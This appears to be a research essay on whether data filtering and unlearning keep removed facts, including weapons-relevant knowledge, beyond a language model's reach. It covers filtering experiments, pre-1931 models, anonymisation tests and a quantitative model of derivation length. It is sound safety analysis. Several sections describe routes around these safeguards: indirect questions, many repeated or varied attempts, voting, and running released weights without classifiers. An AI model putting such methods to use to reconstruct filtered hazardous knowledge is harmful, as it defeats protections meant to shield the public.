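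The filter therefore prevented recall, but the models had little opportunity to derive anything. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, because they only needed answers to single questions. In the second version, the model wrote nothing.

The filtered models did well on their open-book test, which is more relevant to derivation. The models could use facts from the passage that they hadn't learned in training, so a filtered model that derived a fact in its chain of thought could presumably use it in later steps too.

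Chen and colleagues measured a much smaller effect. In a medium-sized model, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would get 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because a third of the margin over guessing disappeared. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score $s$ gives

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this estimate, the unfiltered model had the knowledge to answer about 12% of the questions, and the filtered model about 8%. The prompt included a few sample questions, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The unfiltered model had little measured knowledge to begin with, and the filter left most of it in place.

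In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical content from training data but tried to keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the text of medical articles. When they removed individual medical tokens, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

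The 7,000-fold figure measures how much harder it is to learn to predict medical text from the filtered data. It doesn't measure how hard it would be to derive a medical fact, because a model makes each prediction in a single forward pass. Rathi and Radford also had their largest models answer common health questions in their own words, which left slightly more room for reasoning. The answers were often incoherent or false, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But these were short answers from small chat models, which would be bad at long derivations on any subject.

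Removing tokens also takes away much of a subject's vocabulary, so some of the measured ignorance may come from missing words. A user could use a plain description instead, such as "the big striped cat" for a tiger.

None of the three experiments tested long reasoning, and neither did a later one that compared filtering with a removable store of knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that confines what a model learns about a chosen subject to extra neurons, which the developer can delete. Deleting them worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the researchers again measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic also acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

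### Whether larger models could fill the gap

In both the medicine experiment and the GRAM experiment, removal had a greater effect in larger models. Larger models may still be better at inferring what a filter took out, because without written reasoning the experiments mostly compare how much models learned in training. Larger unfiltered models learn more medicine, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen with size even if the filtered models also get better at inference.

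Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed subject from the few samples that slip through the filter or from a few examples in its context. They mention GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as an older case of learning from little text. It picked up some basic French even though its training documents were in English apart from occasional French phrases.

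A model can also infer a fact by combining pieces of training data that are individually uninformative. In one study, researchers replaced Paris's name with "City 50337" and trained a model on its distances to other cities. The model could name the city without writing out any reasoning, but this was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex structures. In their strongest version, Rathi and Radford hid the medical tokens completely, partly because a model that still sees them as context might learn something about them even if it is never trained to predict them.

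They expect filtering to remain useful even if larger models can infer the removed facts. A model that has to work out a removed subject in its chain of thought produces a lot of text about it, which gives a classifier more chances to detect what the user is asking for. This seems right for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The extra text doesn't help once the developer has released the weights, because users can then run the model without the classifier.

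### Why Anthropic judged narrow filtering insufficient

Jerry Wei, who works at Anthropic on safeguards against misuse, has given a less favourable account of filtering than the company's 2025 study. According to Wei, removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do in those areas. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science.

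Wei also expected the problem to get worse as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they have learned. Anthropic also tried filtering related data, but did not think the result gave enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, partly because developers can update them quickly when someone finds a way around them.

One *Deep Ignorance* author, speaking personally, replied that Wei had left out the details needed to judge this: whether Anthropic ran these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether it measured the effect with textbook questions or realistic agent tasks, and whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replacing removed documents with general biology ones had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology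 knowledge.

The same author suggested that a developer could train one filtered model for most users and then teach the removed material to a second version for registered scientists. They also pointed out that filtering matters more for models with public weights, because those have no classifiers as a backup.

Wei's account fits the idea that models can fill a narrow gap by inference, but there are other possible explanations. The filter may have missed relevant text, or general biology may have been enough to answer the questions. In tests with tools, the models may have looked up the answers. Anthropic hasn't published the measurements that would distinguish these explanations. Even if the models did infer the missing facts, the derivations could have been short, because a narrow filter leaves much related knowledge in place. That would count against the claim that filtering puts facts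 many inference steps away, but it wouldn't show that models can complete long derivations.

### Models trained only on old texts

Another way to remove a discovery is to train a model only on text written before the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, repeat the question and present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and compare it with other models.

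The table gives some of their results. The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a school-level test on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column gives the share of historical events from before the cutoff that the best version of each model could describe and date correctly.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | School science | Events recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
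| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | not tested |

These models are weak. Some of the gap in science scores comes from modern wording and topics, but GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on school science. If such a model fails to discover relativity, we learn very little about how well filtering would work in a frontier model. The models are weak partly because old text is scarce and badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Some automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

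### What GPT-1900 was asked to do

GPT-1900 is the only one of the three trained to attempt something like a rediscovery. Michael Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on more physics texts. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a further stage of reinforcement learning on observations that conflict with nineteenth-century physics. These include the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and blackbody radiation (the light a hot object gives off). The model's task is to explain why the older physics fails.

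This version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The scale is not explained in the card, so the score can't be read as a share of discoveries made. Hla also chose the point in training where the score was highest, which probably inflates it slightly.

The prompts supply a lot. Someone has already picked out the observations that matter, and the model knows that its physics is supposed to fail. How much this leaves to discover depends on the wording. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light of frequency $f$ arrives in packets of energy $hf$, where $h$ is a constant. If an electron needs energy $W$ to escape, the fastest electrons should come out with energy

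$$K = hf - W$$

If a prompt states that brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster, the model still has to come up with the idea that light's energy comes in packets. If the prompt adds that $K$ rises in a straight line with frequency, and that the slope is the same for every metal, it already contains most of the formula. Einstein did not have that evidence, because Robert Millikan established the straight line about ten years later.

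The reinforcement learning may have helped too. Whoever designs a reward for good reasoning about these experiments already knows how physicists eventually explained them, so the reward can favour modern explanations even if the training data contains no modern text.

Even complete success would not have tested a long derivation. GPT-1900 can handle only 2,048 tokens at once, including the prompt, or about 68 lines at 30 tokens per line. The idea that light comes in packets is closer to the kind of hypothesis Zahavy thinks language models can't reach, and the derivation that follows from it takes only a line or two.

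### What Talkie and the 1913 model add

Levine and colleagues did not test whether Talkie could discover relativity. They suggest trying discoveries and inventions from after 1930, such as the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's theory of computation. Their closest test was whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program in Python from examples in the prompt. Those models' training text lacks the whole idea of a digital computer, rather than a single fact, although the examples put some of it back.

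Each model got 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did much worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter forward by five places, and Talkie had to write a function that undoes the shift. It copied the line from the original function and changed a plus sign to a minus. That is a real inference about something outside its training data, but only one step long.

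A longer chain would be difficult for Talkie. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) built its psychology study with Talkie around a structured task, partly because the model is worse than frontier models at staying coherent in long conversations.

Talkie also makes up facts when it lacks knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked it for an SVG (a modern image format) of a pelican riding a bicycle, and it produced a false account of one that "was generated in 1860", including how the pelican sat. A filtered model that lacks a concept could make a similar error early in a derivation.

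Luo and colleagues did not test TypewriterLM on rediscovery either, but they did trace one source of leakage, meaning later text that gets into the training data by accident. The source was library records that date a journal by its first issue, so a series that began before 1913 could bring in much later volumes. This is how information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the model. Talkie also picked up some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany through leakage.

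Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to converse. During that stage, Claude models rated Talkie's answers and took part in practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem for TypewriterLM by allowing only answers built almost entirely from words in an old source passage.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking the chat version of Talkie about events after the cutoff. Under their looser standard, which ignores the date, it could describe only 0.9% of them. This test may miss some leaked events, because under the same standard the model could describe only 53% of events from before the cutoff, which its training data were supposed to cover. If it recalled leaked events at the same 53% rate, about 1.7% of the later events would have leaked. The true share could well be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and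 would be harder to recall.

Even that much leakage could ruin a test of discovery. A few pages on relativity would be enough for a model to recall the theory instead of deriving it, and the experimenters might never find those pages. Leaked text could therefore explain a success by one of these models, and a failure could be due to the model's small size.

### The Einstein test

The Einstein test is a proposal for doing this more carefully. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and assembles everything scientists knew before it. The AI system may train on this material but on nothing later. The testers then describe the problem scientists of the time faced, without hinting at which evidence turned out to matter. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

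The system can also request experiments. If scientists of the period had the result or could have obtained it, the testers supply the data. If not, the system may design its own experiment, and the testers have to arrange for someone to run it. This makes the test fairer as a comparison with Einstein, but then success wouldn't show that the system could reach the discovery by reasoning alone. The proposal doesn't specify how much time and computation the system gets, which would matter a great deal for premise 5, on repeated attempts.

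For filtered facts, passing the test would be much more informative than failing it. Removing everything after 1905 takes away a century of mathematics, measurements and methods. A filter that targets one result leaves nearly all of this in place, so the derivation may be much shorter. A system that rediscovered relativity from old texts could probably rederive many filtered facts that need no new measurements, but one that failed might still derive a fact that takes ten lines to reach from a modern textbook.

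### Discoveries with the names hidden

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers disguise a discovery and give it to an existing model. Yakura and colleagues note that telling a model to pretend it is 1905 doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. In *AInstein* (2025), Mishra, Sahu and colleagues propose rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and asking models to reconstruct the solutions. The knowledge is still in the weights, so a model that recognises the puzzle can recall the solution instead of deriving it.

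The structure of a problem can reveal facts that have been removed from it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers used three historical episodes and two invented ones. They gave the model each episode with its real names, with the names replaced, and with the names replaced and the fit statistics removed.

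| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that, on these episodes, the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers rather than judging the explanations. Relativity was an exception because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever its quantities are called.

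That explanation doesn't fit the invented episodes very well. The model had no history to remember for those, yet its accuracy fell from 83% to 25% without the names. Ordinary names may also carry information that a reader needs to reason about an explanation. Leaving out relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials when the names were replaced and the statistics kept. This is worse than guessing, but with so few trials it could be due to chance.

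*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about solar eclipses in which a program replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders, and the model then chose a wrong answer. Someone who doesn't know which body is the Sun can't work out what blocks its light. A drop in accuracy after renaming can therefore occur because the question no longer contains the information needed to reason about it, as well as because the model fails to recall what it memorized.

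The renaming test also required the model only to choose between two finished explanations. The model didn't have to produce either one, so the test involved no derivation whose length could affect the result.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a similar drop in newer models. The tasks were questions about gene activity that AI agents were meant to answer by analysing data. With the data withheld, three Claude models still got 85% right, as did two versions of GPT-5.6. When the researchers also hid the gene names, accuracy fell to 22% for the Claude models and 20% for the GPT models, about what guessing among four options would give. (These figures leave out a task in which the models recognised the study from its background.)

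So the answers had come from what the models knew about the named genes. The models may have recalled some answers from the published result and inferred others from what each gene does. Hiding the names blocks both, so the experiment can't separate recall from inference.

In another version of the test, the models did reach a missing answer by inference. The researchers hid the gene names and deleted the gene in question from the data. The models checked the other three options, found that none fitted, and chose the one they couldn't find. This worked only because the question listed the possible answers. Multiple-choice tests of filtered knowledge could overestimate what a model can derive for the same reason.

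### Questions that depend on unlearned facts

The most systematic research on whether models can infer deleted facts comes from work on unlearning. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on facts from the public database Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, using three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They then asked the models for each fact directly and through six kinds of indirect question.

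In a chained question, the deleted fact is an intermediate step toward the answer. For example, if a model has to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the question might be "On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" An elimination question requires the model to rule out alternatives until one remains. A backwards question requires it to infer from a false consequence that the premise is false.

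The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that unlearning removed for three of the 18 combinations of model and method. A score of 100 would mean the model no longer got any questions right, and a negative score means it did better than before.

| Model and method | Direct | Chained | Elimination | Backwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
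| Llama 3.1 8B, task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 79.8 | −0.9 |

With PALU, Qwen3-14B lost most of its accuracy on direct questions and none on backwards ones. In 17 of the 18 combinations, at least one kind of indirect question kept more of its original accuracy than direct questions did. Some of this would happen by chance because there were six kinds of indirect question, but many of the gaps are large. A developer who tested a model only with direct questions would often overestimate how much it had forgotten.

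This is still weak evidence that models can rederive facts. Unlearning often leaves a fact in the weights but makes it harder to retrieve, so an indirect question may still retrieve it. Filtering, if it worked, doesn't leave the fact in the weights. Some answers are also easy to guess. A model that has forgotten which country Louis Joseph belonged to might still say Europe because the name sounds French.

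The chained questions also run in the wrong direction, from the deleted fact to something that follows from it. To rederive a fact, a model has to start from what it still knows. The test of deep unlearning by Wu and colleagues is closer to this, since it checks whether the remaining facts about a family imply the missing one. Most questions from Qian and colleagues also join only two facts, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about a fact 50 steps away.

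## How many steps put a fact out of reach

Under $p^n$, each added step lowers the chance of a successful derivation but never brings it to zero. A filtered fact is effectively out of reach for a given model if the chance of picking out the right answer after $K$ attempts is below a chosen level $s$. That chance depends on the recogniser, which is whatever separates right answers from wrong ones, such as an almanac, a laboratory test or a vote.

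Each choice can change whether a fact counts as out of reach. For a fact 500 steps away and a model with $p = 0.99$, one attempt succeeds about 0.66% of the time, so the fact is unreachable for a developer who accepts a risk of 1%, but not for one who accepts only 0.1%. With 100 attempts and a perfect recogniser, the chance rises to 48%. Without a recogniser, someone can only pick one of the 100 candidates at random, so the chance is still 0.66%.

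The 50% level is convenient for comparing models, but it is too lenient for a fact that a developer wants to keep out of reach. The count of attempts should also include those made by everyone who tries. Ten thousand people who each try 100 times make a million attempts, and the protection has failed if one of them succeeds and can tell that the answer is right.

### Repeating the whole derivation

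If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them is free of errors is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p^n)^K$$

Setting $P = s$ and solving for $n$ gives the model's reach, the longest derivation that still meets the level:

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 - (1-s)^{1/K}\right)}{\ln p}$$

With one attempt, this is the horizon formula. The table gives the reach in steps, assuming a perfect recogniser and no repair.

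| Attempts | $p = 0.99$, 90% success | $p = 0.99$, 50% | $p = 0.99$, 1% | $p = 0.999$, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 458 | 693 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 687 | 2,702 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 916 | 4,973 |
| 1,000 | 604 | 724 | 1,145 | 7,271 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,292 | 1,411 | 1,832 | 14,175 |

Reach grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. At $p = 0.99$, once the number of attempts is large, each tenfold increase adds about 229 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the reach by about ten, so a single attempt by a model with $p = 0.999$ gets almost as far as a thousand attempts by a model with $p = 0.99$.

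At 30 tokens per line and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a thousand attempts at a 724-line derivation would cost only about $220. A million attempts at 1,411 lines would cost about $420,000. An even chance of getting at least one correct 2,000-line derivation would take about 370 million attempts and cost about $220 million. So at this accuracy, repetition raises the threshold from dozens of steps to many hundreds before it becomes very expensive.

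Restarting from the beginning also wastes correct work. Liu and colleagues point out that one attempt may solve the first part of a problem and another the second part, while no attempt solves both. Suppose someone can recognise a correct result at line 362 of the 724-line derivation. About 46 attempts at each half then give an even chance of completing it, which costs as much as 46 full attempts instead of a thousand. (Checking every step leads to the local retries described in *Finding and repairing errors*.)

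### Telling the right answer from the wrong ones

With a thousand attempts at 724 steps, the expected number of correct derivations is 0.69. A recogniser that wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates would let through about ten wrong answers, so if there were one right answer, it would be among about eleven accepted candidates. The recogniser can wrongly accept at most 0.07% of bad candidates if right answers are to outnumber wrong ones among those it accepts. This limit falls as fast as the chance of a correct derivation, and at 1,411 steps it is less than one in a million.

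Many real checks are much weaker than this. Suppose the candidates are values for the maximum mass of a white dwarf. Sirius B, a white dwarf with about the mass of the Sun, rules out Chandrasekhar's early figure of 0.91 solar masses but not a figure of 2 solar masses. Independent checks help because their false acceptance rates multiply, but a plausible error, such as a wrong assumption about the star's composition, may pass several of them.

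Checking a candidate can also take longer than deriving it. If each check takes a day in a laboratory, a thousand candidates take almost three years, so the number of tests the laboratory can run limits $K$.

Without an outside recogniser, taking the most common answer is usually best. If no two wrong attempts agree, any answer that appears twice must be right. A thousand attempts at $p = 0.99$ then give at least an even chance of identifying the right answer for chains of up to 636 steps, not far short of the 724 steps possible with a perfect recogniser.

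But wrong attempts do agree. If 1% of them make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, a vote favours the right answer only while $p^n$ is above about 1%, which holds up to about 458 steps. If 10% share a mistake, the limit is about 229 steps. More attempts don't raise these limits, as with votes on single steps.

Liu and colleagues compared voting with a perfect recogniser on pairs of mathematics problems. They had eight reasoning models generate eight answers to the first problem, used one of the two methods to choose which answers to keep, and then measured success on the second problem. For every model, the choice of method changed the result by less than two percentage points. This is weak evidence for voting because the second problem did not depend on the first.

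### Attempts that fail together

The formula for $K$ attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In the same study, the models attempted the 250 double questions from *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*. On average, a model got both answers right in 8.2% of single attempts. With the largest number of attempts (128 for seven models and 32 for the smallest model), at least one attempt got both answers right on 33.3% of the questions.

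If attempts were independent and each had an 8.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time in 32 attempts and almost always in 128. The observed gain matches only about five independent attempts. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because it averages over models and the single attempts used different sampling settings. Each attempt was also limited to 10,240 tokens, which may have made some questions impossible to answer.

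First-attempt accuracy can't reveal this problem. Liu and colleagues found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy on arithmetic problems solved very different shares of them after repeated attempts.

Agents show the same pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to its 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it would keep failing the same third however many times it tried, repetition could raise its success rate from about half to at most about two thirds.

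Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, build such correlation into a statistical model of METR's data. They let an AI's chance of success vary even among tasks of equal difficulty. If the average chance is $q$ and the correlation between two runs at the same task is $\rho$, the chance that all $K$ attempts fail is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{K-1} \frac{(1-q)\varphi + i}{\varphi + i}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

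The table applies this formula to a derivation that one attempt completes 1% of the time. Assuming six runs per task, GPT-5's results near its horizon correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.7. Nobody knows whether the same value would hold for much harder problems.

| Correlation between attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
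| 0.1 | 7% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Correlation can therefore restore most of the protection that repeated attempts seem to remove. But it protects some facts while exposing others, and a developer can't tell which are which from an average.

Someone who knows that failures are correlated across attempts can also vary the attempts by using several models, rewording the question, or starting with an easier problem, as Lupsasca did in his black-hole test of GPT-5.

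Using a better model is a more reliable way to reach facts many steps away than running the same model more times. Sinha and colleagues tried to match the gains from larger models by combining the outputs of parallel runs of a smaller one, but failed. This agrees with the table of attempts, where even a small improvement in accuracy helps as much as a great many repetitions.

### Several routes to one fact

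Most facts have more than one derivation, and a developer may not know the shortest. If the only known derivation takes 300 steps, a model with $p = 0.99$ seems to have a 5% chance of reaching the fact. If a 40-step derivation also exists and the model finds it, the chance is 67%. A known derivation therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of steps needed, and a new theorem or data set in the next model's training data can lower it.

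Extra routes help even when they are no shorter, because they make the search easier. Suppose a derivation has ten points at which the model can continue in two valid ways, only one of which leads to the fact. If the model has to guess, it chooses correctly all ten times in one of 1,024 attempts on average. At $p = 0.99$, this reduces its chance of reaching the fact as much as 690 additional steps would. If both continuations lead to the fact, guessing doesn't reduce that chance.

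Different routes also have different weak points, so attempts by different routes are less correlated than repeated attempts by one route. For example, a model that always makes the same error in the mechanics behind Kepler's third law can still find the law from the table of orbits.

Agreement between routes can replace the recogniser. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two separate 300-step routes, again with $p = 0.99$. About five attempts by each route are right, and the chance that each route produces at least one right answer is about 99%. If wrong answers from the two routes rarely coincide, the right answer will be the only one that both produce. The physicists who studied gravitons had similar evidence for their formula, though with two derivations instead of 200. An error in anything the routes share, such as a false premise, would still pass this test.

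### A short chain with a missing measurement

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid and measure its radius but not its mass, and someone wants to know its surface gravity to within 1%. The derivation takes three steps: calculating the volume, multiplying by the density to get the mass, and applying Newton's law of gravity. But nobody knows the density. If it could be anywhere from 1 to 5 grams per cubic centimetre, uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, a guess has about a one-in-80 chance of being close enough.

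We can compare this with a theorem that takes 300 steps of pure deduction from known axioms. The table shows the chance of success on one attempt.

| Derivation | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.999$ | $p = 0.9999$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three steps, density unknown | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 300 deductions | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| Three steps, density supplied | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The three-step fact is harder to reach at every level of accuracy, and better reasoning barely helps. More attempts don't help either. Eighty well-spaced guesses cover the whole range of densities, but identifying the right one takes a measurement that would make the guesses unnecessary. A proof assistant, by contrast, can identify a correct proof of the theorem. With 100 independent attempts, even the model with $p = 0.99$ would prove it more than 99% of the time.

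So a developer who ranked these facts by the number of steps would put them in the wrong order. The asteroid's gravity stays out of reach only while its density is unmeasured. If a spacecraft flies past and someone publishes the density, the model's chance of deriving the gravity jumps from 1% to 97% at once, with no change in the model. A search tool could have the same effect.

The protection also depends on the precision required. A guess of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre for the asteroid's density is wrong by a factor of at most about 2.3, so anyone who needs only a rough value for its gravity can already get one. Before calling a contingent fact unreachable, one has to state how accurately the user needs to know it and check that it can't be inferred from the retained knowledge.

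### A threshold that moves

The protection from a long chain of deductions weakens as models improve. If a model's horizon is $H$ steps and the horizon doubles in a time $D$, a fact at distance $n$ comes within the horizon after

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{n}{H}$$

The next table is based on three doubling times from METR's work on AI agents, and on the assumption that the horizon in steps keeps doubling at a steady rate. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the full period of its data and every 130.8 days since 2023. METR's newest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

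| Distance | Doublings | At 196.5 days each | At 130.8 days each | At 3.6 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the horizon | 3.3 | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 43 months | 29 months | 24 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 64 months | 43 months | 36 months |

At the fastest rate, a developer would have to make a derivation ten times longer to keep a fact out of reach for one more year. A thousand independent attempts with a perfect recogniser would cancel that delay, because they multiply the length of derivation within reach by about 10.5. For a single attempt, lowering the required success rate from 50% to 1% brings the date forward by 2.7 doubling times, or more if success beyond the horizon falls more slowly than $p^n$.

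The newest doubling time comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the same doubling time from the news site The Information, along with the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's earlier estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the interval was that wide because the older tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

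Errors in the horizon itself make only a modest difference. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that if the estimates of how long tasks take people were off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the most recent doubling rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

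Whether the trend applies to scientific derivations is less clear. METR's older tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The November update added work that requires judgement, and the results were less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

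This suggests that models will be able to derive a filtered fact sooner if the derivation is a long stretch of algebra than if it depends on modelling choices. It also suggests that models are still poor at recognising a correct answer when no program can check it. But models are improving at both kinds of work, and METR has too few judgement tasks to show how fast.

### Why hours cannot be converted into steps

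METR's horizon is measured in human working time, so using it in the formula requires an assumption about how long a person takes to write each line of a derivation. At two minutes per line, a 40-hour week is 1,200 lines. At 20 minutes per line, it is 120. That tenfold difference equals a year of growth in the horizon at the newest doubling rate, and the time per line in real derivations varies much more than this.

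A single model can also have very different horizons in different units. GPT-5's estimated horizon on the running-sum task is 6,800 additions. At ten seconds per addition, a person would need 19 hours to do that many, which is about eight times GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks.

A task's difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a person needs. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian estimated that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. If steps were proportional to minutes, a 30-minute task would have 15 times as many steps as a 2-minute one, and an agent that succeeded on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks. That drop is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant difficulty they found. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose much more steeply, so it increased far more between 30 minutes and five hours than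 between 3 and 30 minutes.

METR's definition of a long task also excludes some long derivations. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could solve them in parallel. A proof with a thousand separate lemmas would have a similar structure. But if the final result needs every lemma, an error in any of them can make it wrong, so the $n$ in $p^n$ must include them all.

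The kind of work matters even more than its structure. METR found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure for real research work and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the newest rate. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on extrapolated horizons and on companies' own measurements of their employees' tasks, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on which tasks are used to measure the time horizon.

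For these reasons, METR's results are better evidence about how fast the threshold moves than about where it is. The filtering experiments don't locate it either, because none of them counted the steps needed to derive a missing fact or tested how many of those steps a model could take. Locating the threshold for a particular harmless fact would require measuring a model's accuracy on the kinds of steps needed to derive that fact, running the whole derivation many times to see how often attempts fail together, and searching for shorter derivations.
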